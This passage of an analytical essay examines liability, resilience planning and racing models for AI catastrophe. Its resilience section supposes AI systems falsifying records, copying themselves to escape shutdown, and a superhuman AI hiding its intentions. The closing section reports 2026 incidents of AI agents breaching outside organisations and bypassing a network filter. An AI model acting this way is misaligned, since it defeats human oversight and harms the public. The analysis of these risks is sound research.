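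Suppose a company that can pay at most $1 trillion is able to release a system with an expected profit of $50 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $16 trillion in damage. These numbers are invented, and the table leaves out any benefit to customers.

| | For the company | For everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected damage | $10 billion | $160 billion |
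| Result | gain of $40 billion | loss of $110 billion |

The same gap discourages safety work. If a precaution costs $20 billion and halves the chance of disaster, it prevents $80 billion of expected damage. But it saves the company only $5 billion, so an owner who cares only about money will not buy it.

### Which remedies for moral hazard would work

Insurers' usual remedies for moral hazard work well for small and medium losses. The simplest is the deductible, which makes the insured person pay the first part of any loss. An AI company without insurance already has the largest possible deductible, which is everything it owns. That gives it a strong reason to avoid a $100 billion accident, but no more reason to prevent a $16 trillion accident than a $1 trillion one, because either would bankrupt it.

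Insurers also charge more to customers who behave dangerously. If an AI company had to buy coverage, an insurer could lower the premium for one that tested its systems well or kept them secure. But setting a fair premium requires data on past losses, and nobody has that data for AI catastrophes. Insurers also cap what they will pay because they can go bankrupt, so the premium doesn't reflect the risk of losses above the cap.

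Friedman proposes that if a company causes a catastrophe and runs out of money, the rest of the industry should cover the remaining damages. Each company would pay according to how risky it was, judged by a formula that might use its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue. American states already do something similar when an insurance company fails. Federal law also makes every nuclear reactor operator contribute, up to a limit, if another operator's accident costs more than its insurance covers.

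If ten AI companies can each pay $1 trillion, the other nine now face a 1 percent chance of together owing $9 trillion, an expected loss of $90 billion. The $20 billion precaution would save them $45 billion, so as a group they have good reason to insist on it and even pay for it. Each alone would save only $5 billion, so they have to reach an agreement and stop anyone from leaving the cost to the rest. Friedman therefore suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law if necessary. He also expects companies to watch their rivals more closely the more reckless they think those rivals have become.

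The proposal would help, but ten companies with $1 trillion each would still fall $6 trillion short in this example, and a disaster caused by one company's AI would probably lower the value of all ten. Friedman also considers rescuing a company before it goes bankrupt, for example if it is close to an important safety discovery. He suggests limiting the moral hazard by making the rescue a loan and taking away the company's government grants. Still, a company that expected a rescue would have less to fear, and every large AI company could claim to be close to such a discovery.

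Friedman acknowledges that all of these payments also depend on a court finding somebody responsible. If a virus spread around the world, investigators might never establish whether an AI system had helped to design it, let alone whose system it was. If a catastrophe killed nearly everyone or destroyed the courts, there would be no one to bring the case and nothing worth collecting. Executives would probably die too, so they would not be protected like a president in a bunker. But each executive would lose only their own life, out of billions lost, after collecting a large share of the profits for years.

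For losses that large, a penalty has to come before the disaster, while the company can still pay and the victims can still sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the company ran. This depends on smaller accidents happening first, so a company lucky enough to avoid them might escape punishment.

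An inspector who can examine an AI system and stop its release can act before an accident, so monitoring does not depend on the company being able to pay damages or on anyone surviving to sue. But the inspector has to understand the system, and Friedman points out that AI companies usually know far more than their regulators. For example, a rule that requires checks only above a certain model size could miss a smaller model that had become just as dangerous. Rival companies know enough to be better inspectors, and shared liability would give them a financial reason to be strict, at least about disasters they would survive to pay for.

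## Plans to survive an AI catastrophe, and the dispute over them

Inspectors and liability rules can make an AI disaster less likely, but they cannot rule one out. Researchers, companies and governments have begun to plan what to do if one happens. They often call the goal AI resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand, contain and recover from harm caused by AI systems.

Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have privately worked through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, according to Curi's Axios report *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026), which also appeared in Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI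 said it did not treat the scenarios in its exercises as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

Little of this planning seems to concern rescue or repair. The executives expect the public to turn on their industry and are mainly hurrying to educate members of Congress so they can influence the laws that follow. The practical plans come mostly from research institutes and regulators.

### From the first alarm to restored service

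Someone first has to notice that an AI system is causing harm. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), compares governments' deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and the European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

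Software can do damage much faster than that. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair them by hand. One estimate put the cost at about $13 billion. AI did not cause the failure, but Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, uses it to show how one firm's mistake can spread through its customers. His paper for RAND, the research institute where Herman Kahn once worked, sets out what households, firms, utilities and governments could do at each stage of an emergency.

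If an AI system caused a blackout, people might at first blame a thunderstorm, so Jackson wants utilities to be able to trace the cause quickly. He also suggests a channel, modeled on the American anti-terrorism campaign "See Something, Say Something," for the public to report misbehaving AI.

The next stage is to isolate the system or shut it down. A firm can prepare by limiting how many orders its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, can place in an hour, or by building in a switch that halts them. Stopping someone else's agent is harder because many customers share a data center, and its operator may be unable to tell whose system is doing the damage. Turning off the whole data center could disable other services that people need in an emergency, so Jackson wants operators to develop ways to shut down one customer at a time.

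It is also unclear who could order a shutdown. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but a city official who suspects that a data center is disrupting the grid might have to negotiate with several companies while the damage spreads. In RAND's Infinite Potential tabletop exercises, players respond to imagined AI crises. According to Jackson, the exercises showed how hard it is to work out in time what to shut down. Players also often held back because they couldn't tell who or what had caused the crisis.

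A shutdown order would not reach every copy of a model either, because people have already downloaded many open-weight models and can run them on their own machines. Curi reports that a required "kill switch" for advanced AI has bipartisan support in the US, but that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems.

Essential services have to keep running while the dangerous system is off or nobody can trust it. Utilities would need manual controls and a second way to communicate. These cost money to maintain, and a company that has rebuilt its operations around AI may no longer have them. Similarly, a hospital that lets AI manage its drug orders still needs some staff who know how to do the job themselves. Jackson also suggests that households keep some money in an account their AI agent cannot access.

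Engineered disease requires different preparations. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, wants to fund defenses that would work against many pathogens, including protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical treatments. Masks and clean air would matter most early in a pandemic, before a vaccine exists. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. The grants also cover cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people.

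The last stage is to restore normal service. After a storm, a power company clears fallen trees and repairs its lines. After an AI incident, the lines might be intact, but engineers would have to clear what Jackson calls "information debris" from the company's control systems. Governments would also have to investigate what happened and perhaps cover losses too large for insurers, as the United States arranged to do for terrorism after September 11, 2001.

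China has added AI to the emergency system it already used for floods and epidemics. Its emergency law sets out four phases, in which officials try to prevent disasters and prepare for them, watch for signs that one is coming, respond when it strikes, and rebuild afterward. In February 2025, a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI and define four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues point out that China's AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and security breaches, rather than catastrophes.

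### Which stages need people in control

Most of these plans assume that people still control the power grid, the networks and the buildings. This is reasonable after a malfunction or a criminal attack. The assumption may fail after a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily stop them. The table compares the two cases.

| Stage | After a malfunction or an attack by people | If AI systems resist |
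|---|---|---|
| Detecting the incident | Engineers can usually trust some of their logs and alarms | The systems might falsify the records |
| Isolating or shutting down | Operators can cut power or network connections | The systems may have copied themselves elsewhere |
| Running services without AI | Staff switch to manual controls | This works only for equipment that the systems cannot reach |
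| Defending against disease | Masks and clean air work whoever made the pathogen | They still work, but the systems might release another pathogen or disrupt supplies |
| Restoring service | Repairs begin once the attack is over | Lasting repairs have to wait until people regain control |

Shutdown and restoration depend most on controlling the AI, while defenses against disease depend on it least, because a mask filters air without a computer. A plan could therefore work very well against the cyberattack that the companies expect but be nearly worthless against a capable AI system trying to defeat the plan.

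### Resilience in place of restrictions

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience rather than restrict AI. They argue for this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may be dangerous enough to justify keeping some products off the market.

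Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck. Rival states can match the best models within months, and open-weight models are only months behind. Restrictions therefore delay the spread of AI only a little. To delay it longer, a government would have to license new models, restrict open ones, and keep tightening the rules as the technology improved. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could then make all these restrictions ineffective, and society would have no other defense prepared.

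Kapoor and Narayanan use the early internet as an example of resilience. At first, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Companies responded by fixing flaws faster, paying people who reported them, and testing their software automatically, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Anyone could download the testing tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had deeper access to their own systems. Similarly, governments can guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker would need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice from an AI.

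This argument is strong when people use AI as a tool for attack, but the essay barely discusses AI systems that get out of control. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by the same writers, considers systems that pursue the wrong goals and still recommends resilience as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks." It argues that drastic measures based on fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse.

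The harder problem is that a government could decide against restrictions because of a protection that it never builds, like the stocked shelters in Reagan's evacuation program. Kapoor and Narayanan think a restriction is harder to justify when a government could invest in resilience instead, but they admit that the American government has invested little in it and is bad at work that needs many agencies to cooperate. They also warn that if governments neglect resilience, events may force them into the severe restrictions they hoped to avoid.

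### A backup for safeguards that fail

In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi gives resilience a more modest role, as a backup for the safeguards that companies build into their models. Users can sometimes bypass or remove these safeguards.

The essay uses the example of an AI system that can write convincing fraudulent emails. Enforcing laws against fraud may discourage people from sending them, which is avoidance. Better spam filters stop some of the emails from working, which is defense. Insurance or compensation repays the victims, which is remedy. A company would still try to make its model refuse to write the emails.

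Bernardi compares this to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also build flood defenses. Another comparison is with road deaths, which began to fall around 1970, partly because of seat belts and airbags, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Both precedents are encouraging because the best studies of seat-belt laws and most experiments on geoengineering found little sign of added carelessness. But a seat belt protects the driver who decides how fast to go, whereas AI resilience would mostly protect the public from decisions that companies make.

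In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies assume prevention will work and leave companies to improvise if it fails. Mengesha writes that this argument "does not weaken the case for prevention," which still ranks first for risks to human survival, and considers where additional effort would do the most good. Companies invest too little in preparing for failure because everyone shares the benefit, while each company bears the cost of slowing down or keeping people on standby.

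Mengesha's proposed remedy is a registry of emergency plans. A public authority would describe possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, utilities and government agencies would each file a plan that covers what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Before a crisis, the authority could then spot gaps such as two companies each expecting the other to shut something down.

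Zhang and colleagues put much less weight on recovery. They compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes and recovery to fire escapes, and say they are more interested in the codes. They want Chinese regulators to make developers commit in advance to specific safety measures that would take effect when a model reached a dangerous level of ability.

### If there is nobody left to recover

Some people are most concerned about an AI catastrophe that would leave no one to carry out a recovery plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth.

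Unlike an earthquake, an AI system trying to take over would have good reason to defeat the rescue services, and it could read published emergency plans. It might also try to leave no survivors who could build a rival. If this is right, a plan to restore power within two weeks is as useless as Waskow thought fallout shelters were. The plan could even do harm by diverting effort from preventing anyone from building the system.

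The argument is weaker if control can fail by degrees. Mengesha describes a model that escapes its developer's control by copying itself but fails to make itself more capable. People could still fight such a system, and being able to find and disconnect a few data centers might decide the outcome. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view could answer that a superhuman system would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. Containment measures are therefore worth having unless one is confident that the first serious loss of control would also be the last. Plans for restoring services would not help in the case Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

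### Jackson's case for resilience as an advantage

Jackson comes closest to the old argument that shelters would strengthen a country's position. He begins with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents," which is that failures in complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents common. Each might cost millions or billions of dollars without being a national catastrophe.

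He then asks which country would do best in such a world. He thinks the sprint to the most advanced system, the focus of much of the policy debate, would give way to a marathon in which countries collect the benefits of AI year after year and bear the costs of its accidents. A country that finished second in the sprint could overtake the winner by handling accidents better. In his illustration, its accident costs are only 5 percent lower than the winner's.

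How much that 5 percent matters depends on how bad the accidents are. In the next table, AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits, and the winner starts five years before the runner-up. The dollar figures and the five years are invented.

| Winner's yearly accident costs | Winner's yearly result | Runner-up's yearly result | When the runner-up overtakes, counted from the winner's start |
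|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | gain of $80 billion | gain of $81 billion | after 405 years |
| $98 billion | gain of $2 billion | gain of $6.9 billion | after about 7 years |
| $102 billion | loss of $2 billion | gain of $3.1 billion | as soon as it starts |

A small advantage in resilience changes the outcome only if accidents cancel out nearly all the benefits. Jackson himself expects resilience to matter less in the mildest future he considers.

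He takes Cold War civil defense as a precedent because it asked households, firms and local governments to contribute to national strength. At the end of the paper, he lists what resilience would do for each of five AI "races," including those for economic and military advantage. He writes that such measures, as hedges against the dangers of AGI, "support national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability." They would also backstop some of the more worrying military uses of AI.

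Supporters of the bargaining case for shelters thought that a protected country could more safely stand firm. Jackson suggests that a resilient country can more safely race, an argument that critics of shelters would have recognized. In both arguments, protection is valuable partly because it supports a dangerous activity.

But resilience differs from shelters in two large ways. First, shelters could add bargaining strength only if Soviet leaders noticed them and believed in them, whereas resilience would help a country even if no rival knew about it, because the country would lose less in its own accidents. Second, Jackson's paper could persuade a government to slow down and prepare rather than race, because finishing first is worth less if the runner-up can learn from the winner's mistakes, avoid most of its debts and still overtake it. Jackson also describes resilience as a way for countries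 outside the race to insure against being run over by those in it.

Jackson's choice to set aside extreme scenarios matters more. He says this "should not be read as an argument against prevention," and that prevention alone is not enough. He adds that moderate accidents could be steps toward extreme ones, which would make them a chance to put useful measures in place early. But racing could also make extinction more likely, and a manual backup for the power grid would do little to prevent that.

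Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI disasters people could recover from would kill an expected 200,000 people a year, and that AI also has a 0.1 percent chance each year of killing all 8 billion. Resilience that halves the first figure saves 100,000 lives a year. But if it also encourages racing that raises the chance of extinction from 0.1 percent to 0.10125 percent, the added expected deaths cancel that gain. Someone who thinks extinction impossible would calculate a break-even ratio of 2, and could accept much more racing before resilience did harm. Whether the sentence about racing is alarming therefore depends largely on the scenarios that the paper leaves out.

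### Whether anyone cites resilience as a reason to proceed

Critics of shelters argued in open letters, pamphlets and magazine articles that planning to survive a catastrophe makes leaders readier to risk it. Hardly anyone seems to have made this argument against AI resilience. Neither Jackson nor Kapoor and Narayanan discuss whether the ability to recover might make companies or governments bolder.

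One objection to publicly funded resilience is that it creates moral hazard. Suppose taxpayers fund measures that halve the damage from AI accidents. An accident that would have cost $800 billion now costs $400 billion, and the company liable for it saves the difference without having paid for the protection, so it has less reason to prevent accidents. The effect would be strongest for accidents the company could afford, since a large enough one would bankrupt it either way. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies," but an economist worried about moral hazard would want the companies to pay for some of it.

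In its public statements, OpenAI comes close to using resilience as a reason to proceed. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called an "AI resilience ecosystem" essential and compared it to cybersecurity, which had reduced the internet's risks "to a level society could live with." People then trusted the internet enough to build their lives and economies on it. The same document raised the possibility of slowing the whole field and said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. Zaremba wants resilience to reduce the risks of AI "so that society can maximize its benefits." In these texts, OpenAI and Zaremba both expect AI to keep advancing, but neither claims that a company may release something more dangerous because society could recover from it.

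OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan argues that resilience requires wider access to protective technologies. This is an argument for giving more people powerful tools because defenders need them, not because a disaster would be tolerable.

Governments do not seem to rely on resilience in this way either. According to Jackson, the American AI Action Plan is to gain national advantage by developing and deploying AI quickly. China's plans include early warning and emergency response, but not as a source of national advantage. Both countries are already competing hard without claiming that their people could withstand a resulting catastrophe, much as Kennedy ran great risks over Cuba while the American public was largely unprotected.

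The registry of emergency plans could accidentally create the missing link between planning and risk-taking. Mengesha suggests that companies with good plans might receive lighter regulation. This may be a fair trade if the plan would work, but if it is what Clarke called a fantasy document, the company gets more freedom for a plan that wouldn't work. Mengesha also suggests that companies post a bond and lose it if they fail to act when their own plan says they should. This would punish a company that ignored its plan, but not a company that followed a bad plan.

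Believing that a disaster is inevitable may be more dangerous than being confident of recovery. The Boston professors had the same worry about families with shelters. Curi reports that many leading AI researchers and executives already think a major incident is inevitable. Someone who thinks so may see little point in holding back. Unlike the families with shelters, an AI company can prevent at least the disasters that its own systems would cause.

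Defenders of resilience can argue that many of the measures are worth having anyway. A hospital that fixes its software is safer from ordinary criminals, and cleaner indoor air reduces natural infections. Protecting against these other dangers also raises the amount of extra risk-taking needed to cancel the benefit, as protecting against accidental wars did for shelters. Suppose clean air would halve the deaths in any pandemic, and half of the pandemic risk is natural. AI companies would have to triple their half of the risk to cancel the gain, whereas doubling it would be enough if all the risk came from them. This argument is weaker for measures that deal only with AI, such as equipment for shutting down one customer in a data center.

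Planning can also frighten the planners. Officials have less reason to feel safe after an exercise in which nobody could work out what to switch off, and Kennedy seems to have left his 1961 briefing more cautious. A registry could do the same for companies by making them write down beforehand which losses they would accept, and Mengesha expects them to resist it for that reason. The sobering effect depends on the bad news reaching the people who decide, and supporters of crisis relocation did not always pass on the conditions attached to FEMA's survival estimate.

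## Whether AI developers and states would take more risk

A president had to decide whether to risk nuclear war only in an occasional crisis, but an AI developer constantly decides how much computing power to spend on stronger models, how long to test them and when to release them. The danger comes from building and using AI, so a disaster can happen without anyone choosing to attack. Developers also see rewards sooner. A company can start charging for a better model on the day it comes out, while a president who stood firm over Berlin gained something only if the other side backed down.

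Rivals also share the risk of an AI disaster. American shelters would have protected Americans in a war that killed Russians, but an AI system that escaped control could ruin a careful company along with the reckless one that built it. Each company therefore wants its rivals to be cautious but also wants to get ahead of them. Economists and political scientists have modeled this conflict with equations that can help show what a recovery plan would change.

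### From rival teams to rival states

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team is tempted to skimp on safety because the first AI will be very powerful. According to the abstract, the danger can increase with more teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more information about one another.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, applies similar reasoning to two states competing over a risky military technology. Each state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. The model sets a state's loss at 1 if there is a disaster, less than 1 if it loses the race, and 0 if it wins.

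In one numerical example, the harm from losing is set at 0.3. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states can hold back. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both always use it. Safety research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make the race more dangerous, even though the technology itself would be safer. This is risk compensation in response to a lower probability of harm.

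A recovery plan reduces the damage from a disaster instead. Stafford and colleagues do not model such a plan, but its effect can be inferred from their payoffs. Suppose a plan cuts each state's loss from a disaster from 1 to 0.6, while the loss from being beaten in the race stays at 0.3. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the states' choices, so they would behave as if the loss from a disaster were still 1 and the loss from being beaten had risen to 0.5. In the model's safest equilibrium, a greater loss from being beaten never lowers the risk of disaster and sometimes raises it.

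If the harm from losing were 0.7, a state with the same plan would prefer the disaster to defeat. The model's assumptions rule out this case, but it might well apply to a government that saw its rival's victory as intolerable.

### When two companies would slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to. Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete stop to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies' maximum speed. There is no danger as long as neither company's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. Once either company's does, a disaster can strike at any time, and it permanently ends both companies' profits.

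Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing only as fast as safety knowledge advances. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a year of full-speed development raises a company's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Suppose also that safety knowledge advances at half the companies' full speed, and that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far they get ahead of that knowledge.

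If both companies race, each gains an extra half-year of development every year. This adds about 5 percent to its profit, after subtracting the harm from its rival's progress. If the risk of disaster is below 5 percent a year, racing is worth the risk and lasting restraint is impossible. Slowing down against a rival that races regardless costs a company about 10 percent a year. If the risk is above 10 percent, the company does better by slowing down for a while, so a permanent race is not stable. Between 5 and 10 percent, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

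| Speed of safety progress, compared with top development speed | Only racing lasts | Racing or pacing can last | Only pacing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Risk below 5 percent a year | 5 to 10 percent | Above 10 percent |
| 90 percent | Risk below 1 percent a year | 1 to 2 percent | Above 2 percent |

Faster safety progress favors pacing because a company gains less extra development by racing. Higher risk does too, because the company has more to lose.

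Fudenberg and Koh leave out recovery, but its effect follows from their equation if a plan saves the same share of both companies' future profits. Saving 40 percent would have the same effect on their choices as making disaster 40 percent less likely. In the table's first row, companies facing a 7 percent risk would treat it as 4.2 percent, and pacing would collapse. Pacing carried no risk, so the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 7 percent a year, an increase that no plan could offset by only reducing the damage.

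At a 3 percent risk, however, the companies were already racing at full speed, so the plan would reduce the damage without making them more reckless. The effect of recovery in this model therefore depends on whether the companies are close to one of the limits, and nobody has measured where real companies are.

Pacing also requires each company to notice when the other speeds up. If a company releases its models a year after building them, it could secretly race for that year and gain a lead worth half a year of full-speed development before its rival responded. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay before a rival notices. By the same inference, a recovery plan would make pacing harder to sustain, because a company would have less to fear from the race its cheating set off.

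Information about rivals therefore helps here, although it increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Teams in that model decide only once, so they cannot use what they learn to reward or punish a rival later.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which three companies go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months, and the extra time for safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements.

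In this model, a catastrophe destroys every company's stake, whichever company caused it. Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce the total hazard over the whole period before a company accepts the delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, but a racing company requires 8.3 points. It requires 0.5 points more because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and another 7.5 because delay hurts its chance of winning the main commercial prize.

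Competition for the prize accounts for much of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but its share depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the competition first closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing it after making each company count all the danger it adds closes only 39 percent, because each problem multiplies the effect of the other. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the figures fall to 69 and 20 percent. Gan also set the strength of the competition so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. A fast race is therefore built into the model, and its results are not evidence that one is happening.

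The companies offset part of the benefit of better safety research by speeding up, much as drivers partly offset the benefit of safer cars in the studies that found partial compensation. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent at the old speed, but the companies then speed up and raise it to 66 percent. With larger improvements too, speeding up cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, in September 2026. Gan therefore expects it to slow them little, because it calls for safety controls and audits but lets each company choose its speed.

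Recovery could have a stronger effect on speed, though this is again an inference, because Gan does not consider recovery. A company facing a 75 percent chance of catastrophe expects to keep 25 percent of its stake. Cutting that chance by one percentage point raises the expected share to 26 percent, an improvement of 4 percent. If a plan would save 40 percent of the stake in a catastrophe, the company expects to keep 55 percent. The same cut in risk then improves the expected share by only about 1 percent, while winning the prize is worth proportionally as much as before.

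With about a quarter of their former reason to slow down, the companies would race as fast as the model allows, finishing in 14.6 months with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. If the plan also cut the public's losses in a catastrophe from 100 to 60, expected losses would still fall, from 75 to about 49, because the chance of catastrophe was already 75 percent and the companies could not raise it much further. If the starting risk were low, they could raise it by much more.

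### Saving the public and saving the company

In both models, companies count only their own losses. A plan that saved millions of lives but still left the companies bankrupt would not change their choices, so no added risk would offset the lives saved. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to everyone else.

Masks, cleaner air and manual controls for the power grid mainly protect the public. The executives who worked through disaster scenarios expected people to turn against their industry afterward, so these measures might do little for a company's future profits. A government promise to rescue AI companies would help the companies much more, though it might not save any lives. Protecting the public could still lead a company to take more risk, because it would owe less in damages after a disaster.

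States are different because many of their leaders do care how many citizens die, so the critics' old argument applies more directly to a government deciding whether to speed up a national AI program than to a company deciding when to release a product. Jackson's suggestion that resilience would support national racing is about government decisions of this kind.

### An imaginary race with real players

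In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play companies in a simple race. In every round, each player chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and immediately earned them more points. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

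Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. That chance was the share of rounds the player had played unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The main regressions covered 338 participants.

Players made no fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they made more when it was 10 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but in both the regressions and the discussion, lower risk went with more unsafe play. Risk compensation thus appeared after a very large cut in risk but not after a moderate one.

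The rules may help explain why. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player who makes one unsafe choice in a nine-round race wins the whole prize, earning about 110 points instead of 59. The chance of a setback is 10 percent if the maximum chance is 90 percent and 7 percent if it is 60 percent, so playing unsafe once is a good bet either way.

The rival's last move predicted players' choices better than the maximum risk did. In one of the simpler regressions, players' odds of choosing the unsafe option were more than twice as high if their rival had just chosen it. The link was weaker in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also warn that none of these regressions shows that one move caused the next.

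The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe, but this result was clear in only one of the two fullest regressions. After a round in which a player had chosen unsafe and the rival had chosen safe, the estimated relationship reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe.

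The experiment is only indirect evidence about recovery plans. It varied the probability of a setback, while a recovery plan reduces the damage. A setback also hurt only the player who had it, so players did not have to fear a rival's recklessness or a shared disaster. They had no customers, investors or governments to answer to. If real developers copy their rivals, as the players seem to have done, a recovery plan that led only one company to take more risk could still speed up the others.

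### When some disasters allow no recovery

In the racing models, a disaster that bankrupts the companies counts the same as one that kills everyone. In the earlier example of resilience and racing, only the chance of extinction rose, but careless development could also make survivable disasters more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one AI disaster in ten would cause human extinction. A recovery plan cuts the loss in the other nine from 100 to 60 but encourages developers to take more risk, which raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 5 to 6 percent.

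| | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of any disaster | 5 percent | 6 percent |
| Yearly chance of a survivable disaster | 4.5 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Loss in a survivable disaster | 100 | 60 |
| Expected survivable loss a year | 4.5 | 3.24 |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 0.5 percent | 0.6 percent |

The plan looks like a success if we count only survivable disasters. Survivable losses fall by more than a quarter, and the chance of disaster rises by a factor of 1.2, well below the break-even ratio of 1.67.

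Whether the plan is worth having depends on how losses from survivable disasters compare with losses from extinction. If a loss of 100 means 100 million deaths, the plan prevents an expected 1.26 million deaths a year in survivable disasters, but the extra tenth of a percentage point of extinction risk adds an expected 8 million deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Counting both kinds of disaster, the break-even ratio is only 1.04, so the plan would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of disaster above about 5.2 percent.

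The plan does more good than harm only if a survivable disaster would kill more than about 635 million people. That threshold is higher if we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

A plan can avoid this problem if it also makes disasters less likely to end in extinction. If being able to find and disconnect an escaped system cut the share of disasters that end in extinction from one in ten to one in twelve, the yearly chance of extinction would stay at 0.5 percent despite the extra risk-taking. Containment therefore deserves more weight than it would for its effect on ordinary accidents alone.

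### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run of that kind, which it restarted on August 28, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days later, it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

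Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after the report.

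OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that the pause covered the training and testing of the company's most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October.

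These pauses show that developers will slow down somewhat when their own systems visibly get out of control, even with rivals close behind. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that higher risk favors restraint, if the incidents made the companies think a disaster was more likely than they had assumed. But the summer pauses were short and partial, and each company released a new model soon afterward. Outsiders must also rely largely on the companies' own accounts of what they stopped.

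The pauses cannot show whether recovery plans make developers bolder, because society's ability to recover did not suddenly change between July and September, when the developers' behavior did. But the companies learned which safeguards had failed and had reputations to repair, and by September OpenAI also faced a Senate investigation. Any of these could explain a pause, and new safeguards could explain a restart.

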